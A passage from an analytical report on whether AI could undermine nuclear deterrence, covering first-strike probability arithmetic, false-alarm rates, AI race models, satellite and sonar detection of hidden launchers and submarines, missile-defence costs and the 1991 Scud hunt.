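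The detection rate is only part of *p*, because the attacker must also send each launcher's position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves, as Horowitz stresses. If detection succeeds 98 percent of the time, sending the position 98 percent and hitting the launcher 99 percent, *p* is about 95 percent. AI that made detection perfect but improved nothing else would raise *p* only to about 97 percent, and the chance of destroying every launcher from 0.6 percent to about 5 percent.

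The 0.6 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that the attacker's tracking network fails completely on 5 percent of days, perhaps because of jamming, and works perfectly on the rest. The attacker still has a 95 percent chance of destroying any given launcher, and the average number of survivors is still five. But its chance of destroying all 100 rises to 95 percent, and all 100 survive on the days the network fails. In a milder case, the network fails on 4 percent of days, and on the rest the attacker destroys each launcher independently with 99 percent probability. The overall chance of destroying any given launcher is again about 95 percent, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 35 percent.

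Correlated failures help an attacker most if it can predict them, because it can then delay its strike until conditions are favorable. Failures it cannot predict are dangerous to it. A program that was not trained on a certain kind of decoy may mistake every copy for a real launcher, and the attacker might discover the error only when the real launchers fired back. A defender can hide its launchers in several different ways so that one breakthrough does not expose them all.

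Tests may not reveal which situation the attacker is in. An attacker with a true success rate of only 97 percent per launcher would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score against 100 mock launchers. A real opponent would also try to fool the attacker in ways the testers had not thought of.

Defenders can respond by building more launchers. Schelling imagined a country that needed 100 missiles to survive, facing an attacker whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying one. If the country had 200 missiles, the attacker would need slightly more than 200 of its own to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 it would need more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Each round of attack destroys only half of the missiles that are left, so the attacker needs more missiles per target as the arsenal grows. Greater accuracy removes much of this advantage. If an attacker could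 destroy 99 percent of a country's launchers, the country would need 10,000 for an average of 100 to survive.

The survival arithmetic covers only land-based launchers, so a country with missile submarines is much safer than the table suggests. It also assumes that the defender does not launch on warning.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear attack on any given day. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, it is tempting to think that an attack is 99 percent likely. The real figure is about 1 percent:

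0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

In a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so roughly one alarm in 100 would be real. Detecting attacks more reliably barely helps, because even if the system never missed one, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to one per million days would raise that share to about 50 percent.

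The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 10,000, the same alarm from the same system means there is about a 50 percent chance that an attack is under way. If the daily chance rises to one in 1,000, that probability is about 91 percent.

If the costs stay the same, these figures can be compared with the threshold for striking first. In peacetime, a 1 percent chance is too low for either government in the earlier example to fire. In the milder crisis, a government with a threshold of 0.9 waits and one with a threshold of 0.4 fires. AI could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous by making a first strike against the rival's launchers look more effective, even if the warning system doesn't change.

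A second sensor can help a lot if its errors are independent. Suppose that in peacetime, an alarm from one system means a 1 percent chance of a real attack. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds the alarm, the chance rises to 99 percent. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises to only about 2 percent. Two programs that learned from the same data could easily share mistakes. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train attack-warning algorithms on simulated data, because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks. For the same reason, nobody can measure the algorithms' detection rates directly.

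Governments also choose how sensitive their warning systems are. A government that requires less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but react to more false alarms. Schelling thought this trade-off could make fear spiral even between rational governments. When one side thinks an attack has become more likely, it makes its warning system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and does the same. Depending on the details of the trade-off, the danger may settle at a higher level or keep rising.

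Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react less readily. In the symmetrical version of the model, they would do best to have no warning systems at all. But an agreement to react less readily would be hard to enforce, because each government can see the other's equipment but not how long the other will wait to be sure. Software makes this harder, since an operator can change an alarm threshold without any visible sign. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, although he warned that some improvements could lead to more false alarms.

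### Cutting safety to win a race

Competition can also lead governments to deploy systems before they are safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

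A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of all cases if there are *n* teams. The gain and the extra risk balance when *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*).

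With two teams, and enmity and µ both set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If µ is 2, skill matters more and cutting corners gains less, and the risk falls to zero. With µ still at 2 but five teams instead of two, the risk rises to 60 percent.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to take more risk too. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

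This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and uses a number called decisiveness to describe how much a small lead matters. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 99 percent of the time at 50. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and publicly known capabilities are worse than private ones only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, openness mainly reduces competition, because states often learn they are far apart.

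The main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent much more and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the world war alone would explain much of the haste.

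In both of these models, competitors choose their level of safety once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, and the risk of disaster may grow as they advance it. At each point, a firm compares the percentage by which continuing would raise its profits with the risk of losing everything. If another year would add 3 percent to its profits and carry a 5 percent risk of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

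If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they can avoid racing past a certain point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster occurs. In one version of the model, disaster is the only possible outcome if the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality. More transparency does not always help, because it also gives each firm less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first.

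There is some evidence that people who are losing a race behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made participants choose unsafe development more often. The participants were members of the public, mostly from South Africa and Poland, playing a simplified game, so the result is only weak evidence of how defence ministries would behave.

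### One decisive invention or many military systems

Many racing models describe competition for a single enormous prize. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, the winner of a race to superintelligence gains a large advantage, and governments must choose between pausing and accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also concerns an AI takeoff, and separates the effect of the contest from that of a shared risk.

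Most narrow military systems offer much smaller prizes. If an army develops a better program for recognising vehicles, its rivals can copy it or counter it with better camouflage. The work of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that if decisiveness is low, states have little reason to sacrifice safety in any one of these races. But small risks add up across many systems. If a military fields 200 systems, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 18 percent.

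Fudenberg and Koh also model a danger that comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops, whereas a faulty warning program is dangerous for as long as a military relies on it, and most dangerous in a crisis. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to this problem because it studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids using the risky technology unless it catches up.

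Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's carelessness matters, but either side's software could start a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version fits better because the loser's safety counts too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If both states' safety counts equally and enmity is at its maximum, they may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner's safety counted.

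The biggest difference is the meaning of "safety". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that takes full precautions never causes a disaster. This leaves out structural risks, such as a program that finds launchers reliably and so makes both sides quicker to strike. More testing would not solve this problem and might make it worse by making the attacker more confident.

That program also comes closer than any other narrow system to being a decisive invention. Between 95 and 99.9 percent, a small improvement raises an attacker's chance of destroying every launcher from almost none to very good, so two rivals in that range would have a strong reason to hurry. But the state that is behind can escape the danger without better sensors, by hiding its launchers better or building more of them.

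A government that does not know how good its rival's sensors are may assume the worst, so the work of Armstrong and colleagues does not show that governments are safer knowing less about each other's military AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models where states compete over the number of weapons, better information tends to reduce the risk. One of their examples supports this. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by the time the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four.

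### Confidence, hype and distrust

Horowitz proposes a reason besides competition why some governments might take more dangerous risks with AI than others. He hypothesizes that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from faster automated warning or an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and either would add new ways for things to go wrong. But one that expects to lose its arsenal at the start of a war may accept less reliability in exchange for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this.

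Russia is an awkward case because it has a large nuclear arsenal but has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear ones. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Both explanations are plausible, but with only nine nuclear-armed states, it would be hard to separate the effects of confidence, conventional weakness and autocracy. Horowitz says there is too little evidence so far to settle the matter.

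The danger may also change over a technology's life. Horowitz describes an early period of hype, when people overrate a new system and stop looking for its errors. Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. For example, leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were already mature. With more experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz admits that some technologies skip the hype, and that an accident can set adoption back.

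An officer in the hype period might treat a 1 percent chance of attack as near certainty, while a distrustful officer might ignore a program that correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in attack warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He expects the greatest danger when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm but researchers have not yet fixed its serious reliability problems.

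Officers could probably never learn exactly how far to trust an attack-warning program. At one false alarm per 10,000 days, a country would have about two false alarms in 50 years, and probably no real attacks to learn from.

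## Engineering studies of whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

To disarm a rival with 100 mobile launchers, an attacker would need a near-perfect chance of destroying each one. Engineers have studied whether any combination of sensors, software and weapons could achieve that, using the physics of radar and sound, satellite orbits, published prices and simulated attacks. These studies are good at showing what is impossible, but they are a poorer guide to what armed forces can do today because governments keep their best sensors and hiding places secret.

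### From sensor to strike

The attacker's task has six steps. A sensor must collect data from the location of the launcher or submarine, and a person or program must recognise the target in the data. The attacker must then keep track of the target, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves too far. The attacker must also do all this for every target at nearly the same time.

AI helps most with recognition, but it can also combine data from many sensors, predict where a target will go next, and shorten the time between a sighting and an order to fire. It cannot make a camera see through cloud or a missile fly faster. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a submarine-launched missile takes about 10 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres, even on a low, fast path. By then, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost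 7 kilometres away. If the missile took half an hour, the launcher could be 20 kilometres away.

Lieber and Press made the best-known argument that hidden nuclear forces are becoming easier to find. In 2017, they claimed that technology was making both these forces and silos easier to destroy. *AI and ISR*, an online essay that draws on their work, calls concealment the cheaper protection and in many ways the more powerful one, so losing it would matter a great deal. To find launchers, Lieber and Press pointed to radar satellites and drones. To find submarines, they pointed to better acoustic sensors, underwater drones and software that can search huge amounts of data. Most of the engineering dispute since then has been about whether such sensors can follow an entire force, which is much harder than spotting a single launcher.

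### Seeing a launcher from orbit

Satellites are the obvious way to look for launchers, because aircraft cannot patrol over a rival's territory in peacetime and air defences can shoot them down in war. A satellite with an ordinary camera needs daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions occur together over land about 30 percent of the time. They also checked the weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Cameras in orbit could have seen all four at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

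Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into an image, but it can cover only a small area in fine detail. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the frequency shift their motion causes in the echoes, so a launcher can evade it by parking.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites that could track mobile launchers for the US military. The most capable option had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, plus about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that raising this to 75 percent would take 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

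Individual radar satellites have become much cheaper since the CBO study, but the cost of surveying a given area has fallen by half at most, before allowing for inflation. The Finnish company ICEYE builds satellites with a resolution of up to 25 centimetres for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with $1 billion for each satellite in the CBO study. Each ICEYE satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground, so an attacker would need about 100 of them, at a total cost of $0.5 billion to $1 billion, to replace one of the CBO's.

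How often a satellite passes overhead has changed more. A hundred small satellites spread around the Earth leave much shorter gaps between passes than one large one. Replacing the CBO's 88 satellites at that ratio would take about 8,800 small ones, which would have been unrealistic in 2007 but is fewer than the number of Starlink internet satellites now in orbit. The United States is developing a constellation of moving-target radars and plans to launch the first in 2028.

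China has also put a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, in an orbit that keeps it above the same region. Small Wars Journal (2025) puts its resolution at about 20 metres, so a launcher would appear as little more than a dot. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian analysts are alarmed that commercial radar satellites can see through cloud and undermine Russia's traditional camouflage and deception. Their alarm suggests that these satellites are useful on a battlefield, but following every launcher in a country the size of Russia is a much bigger job.

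### Recognising it

A satellite constellation with continuous coverage would produce far more images than people could examine, so the attacker would need software to pick out the launchers. The US military has been training software to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile. Searching images is a narrow task, and probably the one where AI helps most.

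The software must also reject everything that is not a launcher. Suppose 100 launchers share a country's roads with 300,000 heavy lorries. A program that recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the lorries for launchers would report 99 real targets and 3,000 false ones. To cut the false targets to 100, it could mistake only one lorry in 3,000 for a launcher.

A defender can make launchers harder to find by disguising them as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to put a long-range missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that even an analyst with the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet highways. Better software would not have helped, because the images would not have shown any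 difference.

A program can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. In 2021, the US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence scores implied a success rate of 90 percent. Image recognition has improved since then, but a rival has a strong incentive to save its best decoys and camouflage for a real war, so developers cannot train or test their software on them.

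Researchers can also make neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition, misclassify an image by changing it in ways too small for a person to notice. The altered image often fools other, separately built networks, and an opponent can design one without knowing the inner workings of the network it wants to fool. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such attacks. Most of these experiments used digital images rather than real vehicles, although some researchers fooled cars' software with altered stop signs. Fetter and Sankaran report that nobody has found a defence that stops every attack, or an attack that beats every defence.

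An army could learn from its mistakes in a long war, but a government attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have no chance to correct its program. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot missile defence system, which had been built for more advanced missiles that stayed in one piece. Engineers had to make 11 changes to its software.

### Keeping track of a whole force

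An attacker is unlikely to catch every launcher in the open at the moment it decides to strike, so it would have to follow them all for days or weeks beforehand. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), an unsigned research proposal, describes this as a contest over the attacker's uncertainty about where each launcher is. A sighting narrows the set of places a launcher might be, and the set grows again during gaps in coverage. Crews can predict when satellites will pass, so they can move during the gaps and hide the rest of the time.

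The uncertainty grows quickly. During a 30-minute gap, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After a second gap, the area would be four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the possibilities, but covering even the first area would take at least 16 warheads if each could destroy a launcher within 5 kilometres.

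The proposal argues that Lieber and Press overlooked much of this and so overestimated what a few satellites could do. Even 21 radar satellites would leave significant gaps. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) had reached a more mixed conclusion about China's DF-31 missiles. It found that their survival was not guaranteed because of the size of the American arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures would make it doubtful that American radar could track them persistently.

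The most detailed study of the problem is MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran randomised simulations of how well they would detect launchers. MacDonald also modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and planned strikes to tile the areas where launchers might be. Against forces modelled on real ones, the attacker needed 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

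MacDonald did not think that even this would make mobile missiles much more vulnerable, because the countermeasures were cheap or already available. That conclusion has held up better than the price estimate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale claims that the United States or China could today build a satellite constellation that watches launchers continuously, without any help from AI. Crews could then no longer move unseen in the open. But Pimpale also lists countermeasures that a defender could put in place within months. It could jam the radar, deploy decoys, or drive its launchers through mountain valleys that radar cannot see into. It could also cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and opaque cloth to block cameras. According to Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Russia's defence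 minister said in 2019 that at least five divisions of mobile missiles had a laser for dazzling satellites.

Pimpale expects the contest to continue. An attacker could develop satellites that detect exhaust gases drifting through the mesh, and the defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels or run its launchers on electricity. Each step would cost the defender more, until it had replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive network of tunnels in known places. Even then, the attacker would not know where in the tunnels the launchers were.

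Tracking matters only once the launchers have left their bases. Russia and China normally keep them in garrisons at known locations, where an attacker could destroy them without tracking them. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike, and AI would add least to the part of that attack aimed at launchers in garrison.

### How many Chinese missiles might survive

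*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates how China's nuclear forces would fare in an American first strike. It applies a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to China's current forces and those it might have in 2035. China is on course to have 350 new silos by the 2030s, but under the model no more than two or three of the missiles in them would be expected to survive. Private researchers found the silos in commercial satellite images, so the low survival estimate has nothing to do with AI.

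The mobile missiles are more likely to survive. In Wu's model, China disperses them to underground sites in a crisis, which gives American sensors several chances to spot them. In the CSIS calculation, very few would survive a strike in peacetime. In the 2030s, a force on high alert would have at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads left.

Whether such a strike counts as a success depends on what the attacker wants. Thirty surviving warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities, so the strike would not have disarmed China. But some advocates of missile defence think future systems should be able to stop an attack of about that size, which would make the first strike look less suicidal.

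The estimate of 22 launchers depends on detection probabilities derived from Wu's study and on American surveillance continuing to improve, so it shows what would follow from good detection, not that AI will provide it. CSIS also warns against trying to exploit China's weakness. If the United States kept half of its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, it would not have enough left for the attack and would also need conventional cruise missiles, which lack the range to reach silos deep inside China. However, the article treats Israel's destruction of Iranian launchers as a better guide to such an attack than the failed hunt for Iraqi missiles in 1991.

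### Submarines

Seawater blocks most radio waves, including radar, but sound can travel through it for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines without modern AI. It placed underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to bring their missiles within range. The microphones gave a rough position, and American aircraft and submarines then narrowed it down. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were in the mid-1980s.

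Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability. Submarines have become much quieter, and their missiles now fly far enough that Russian and Chinese crews can stay in waters their own navies defend. Machine learning can help separate the faint sound of an engine from ocean noise, but Pimpale expects submarines to keep their advantage if only sonar improves.

A navy can also use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, so it works even against a silent submarine. But its range is only about 50 to 100 kilometres, and the pulses reveal the searcher's position. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so searching all of them at once would take more than 11,000 sonars, each with a range of 100 kilometres. An attacker with good intelligence could search a smaller area, but American submarines spread out across large parts of the Atlantic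 and Pacific.

CSIS describes the current type of Chinese submarine as far noisier than American and Russian ones, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer said in 2018 that even the Chinese submarines were not loud enough to find with high certainty in a crisis. The United States might not need to find them, because CSIS expects American and allied forces to confine them to safe waters near China, from which even their newest missiles could not reach most of the United States.

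Satellites might find a submarine by the waves it leaves on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if it were already pointing at the right spot. When radar scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves. AI cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor, and a patrolling submarine can go slowly.

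Pimpale considers lidar more promising. It measures the reflection of laser pulses and can detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but it does not work through cloud or sea ice. The attacker could wait for good weather, but would need clear skies over all of the submarines at roughly the same time. Magnetic sensors work in any weather, but a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. China has developed a detector that might work from 6 kilometres away, and it would have to be a thousand times more sensitive to work from 60 kilometres.

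Underwater drones could follow a submarine after something else had found it. They would need to navigate and make decisions on their own for weeks. AI could help with that, but other problems are physical. Horowitz points out that a small drone has little room for a power supply, that communicating underwater is difficult, and that even watching the narrow passages some submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. A submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly warships, a tactic the Soviet navy called delousing.

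Pimpale accepts that no single method would be decisive, but thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could combine the methods into a working system within two to four years. The same essay cites a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who expects technology over the next 20 years to help missile submarines more than the forces hunting them. Pimpale replies that this may be true if both sides advance at a similar pace, but that one side could use AI to get many years ahead.

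The attacker would also have very little room for error. A missile submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face 80 to 160 warheads.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A first strike can be less thorough if the attacker can shoot down the warheads that survive it. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors on the ground, each with about a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one. It could do this for only 11 warheads, and there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one got through. If it faced 80 warheads from a single submarine and fired one interceptor at each of 44 of them, about 56 would get through on average.

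Decoys make the problem harder. These interceptors hit their targets in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the balloon down. If the defender could not tell them apart and fired four interceptors at each object, one warhead with ten decoys would use up all 44. Software could help distinguish them, but only if the sensors detected some difference.

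Destroying a missile while its engines are still burning avoids the decoys, because the missile has not yet released them. The space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, are meant to do this. But most interceptors will be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missile takes off.

Stein and colleagues calculate how many the United States would need. Suppose that a missile burns for 100 seconds, that the system takes 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor, and that the interceptor travels at 4 kilometres a second. The interceptor can then reach a missile up to 280 kilometres away:

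4 × (100 − 30) = 280

A circle of that radius is about 1/1,400 of the area the satellites would have to cover to protect against North Korea. Stopping one missile therefore requires about 1,400 interceptors in orbit, and stopping four fired at once from the same place requires more than 5,000. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, about 270 interceptors per missile would be enough. These figures assume that no interceptor misses.

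If automation cut the release time from 45 seconds to 15, the number of interceptors needed against the 100-second missile would fall by more than half. But Stein and colleagues warn that 15 seconds would leave practically no time for a human decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

A rival could respond by building missiles that burn faster, launching cheap decoys, or attacking the interceptors. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. FPRI adds that spending on Golden Dome gives Russia more reason to develop nuclear weapons that could destroy large numbers of satellites at once, including the ones that track launchers.

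### Whether AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale argues that most of these obstacles are problems of cost. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the country with the missiles can outbuild the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would be 1 to 10. A country planning a first strike could then afford to defend itself against the missiles its strike failed to destroy.

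Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. This estimate rests partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales. Most of the work in these categories is mental work that AI might do.

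Making and launching the rockets accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 percent of costs, so even if AI reduced every other cost to zero, the total would fall only to between a third and a half of its present level. A tenfold reduction would also require savings in production. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive partly because of the mental work that went into them. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale calls mass production the greatest technical uncertainty, because much of the necessary knowledge is not written down where an AI could learn it.

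The estimated cost of space-based interceptors depends heavily on these assumptions. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost about $20 billion. The same constellation would cost about $550 billion at the prices that Stein and colleagues use, even though they call their price per interceptor a best case.

| Cost of 100,000 interceptors | Pimpale's prices | Stein and colleagues' prices |
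|---|---|---|
| Building them | $10 billion ($100,000 each) | $130 billion ($1.3 million each) |
| Launching them | $10 billion ($100 per kilogram) | $420 billion ($4,200 per kilogram) |
| Total | $20 billion | $550 billion |

Launch costs account for more than three-quarters of the difference. Pimpale's figure depends on SpaceX making its Starship rocket fully reusable, which is not mainly an AI problem. Stein and colleagues use the price SpaceX charges customers, and note that the company's own costs may be closer to $860 per kilogram. They also expect about a fifth of any constellation to need replacing every year.

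Even very cheap interceptors might not reverse the ratio, because most of them are out of range at any given moment. Pimpale assumes that each extra missile in a salvo from one place requires another 10,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $2 billion at Pimpale's prices. With the more favourable figure of 270 interceptors per missile, the cost falls to $54 million. Defending would cost less than attacking only if each of the rival's missiles cost more than that, and in Pimpale's example a missile costs $1 million. A rival could also raise the cost of defence by building missiles that burn faster.

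Ground-based interceptors fit Pimpale's argument better because they do not have to be overhead when the missile is launched. Pimpale expects AI to help cut their price from $70 million each to about $3 million and suggests putting many small kill vehicles on each one. The interceptors would still have to deal with decoys, so Pimpale proposes using lasers to push each object slightly, which would move a light decoy but not a heavy warhead.

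Pimpale's scenario requires much more than narrow AI. The systems need not be superintelligent, but they must be able to do almost all routine office work and most programming, and also help with engineering, physics and project management. Pimpale expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but progress has been faster, and by late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress does not carry over directly to designing and building reliable hardware, because someone still has to run the physical tests.

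The finished satellites and interceptors could run on narrow software, so broad AI would be needed mainly to design them. Tracking mobile launchers does not require broad AI even at the design stage, because it needs only known sensors and software that recognises vehicles.

### AI that helps the hider

Horowitz doubts that better surveillance will be enough for a disarming strike, because so much could go wrong while the rival is actively trying to hide its forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also expected nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding, because it can create deception as well as see through it.

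Satellites can locate a launcher or mobile command post by its radio transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran point out that generative AI could produce large numbers of false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and that a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. With 200 decoys for each of 50 command posts, an attacker that could not tell them apart would have 10,050 targets instead of 50.

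Pimpale answers that the country with better AI will adapt faster, so if a defender finds a countermeasure, the attacker will soon find a way around it. This argument is more convincing for submarines than for mobile launchers. A defender could cover roads with mesh and cloth within weeks or months, while even an attacker with very good AI would probably need a year or two to put new satellites in orbit. New submarines would take at least five to seven years, by Pimpale's estimate, whereas the system for finding the old ones might take two to four. Crews could go deeper and slower in the meantime but could not make an old submarine much quieter. A country that relies on submarines may therefore have more to fear from a rival's large lead in AI than one that relies on mobile launchers, even though submarines are much harder to find today.

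## Evidence from recent wars

Air forces have hunted mobile missile launchers in several wars, and the results help check the engineering estimates. The closest test of AI-assisted counterforce is the 2026 war against Iran, when the United States used an AI system to help choose targets. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is imperfect. The evidence is also poor, because governments at war exaggerate their successes and most of the contrary figures come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

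### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds in 1991

During the 43-day Gulf War, the US-led coalition made about 1,500 strikes on targets connected to Iraq's ballistic missiles, most of them versions of the Soviet Scud. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. American planners had thought Iraq owned only 36. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a post-war study quoted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit were probably decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked like launchers to radar and heat sensors.

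Pilots often could not attack a launcher even when they knew roughly where it was. They saw 42 launches but found the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. According to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire, while the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. When British special forces found a launcher, the air attack came 50 minutes or more later.

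Iraq still fired fewer missiles as the war went on, with 49 in the first ten days and 39 in the next thirty, according to the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. The survey attributed the decline to disruption, as crews worked under threat of attack and aircraft struck the routes to their launch sites. A fall in missile fire is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has destroyed the launchers.

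### Israel's campaign in June 2025

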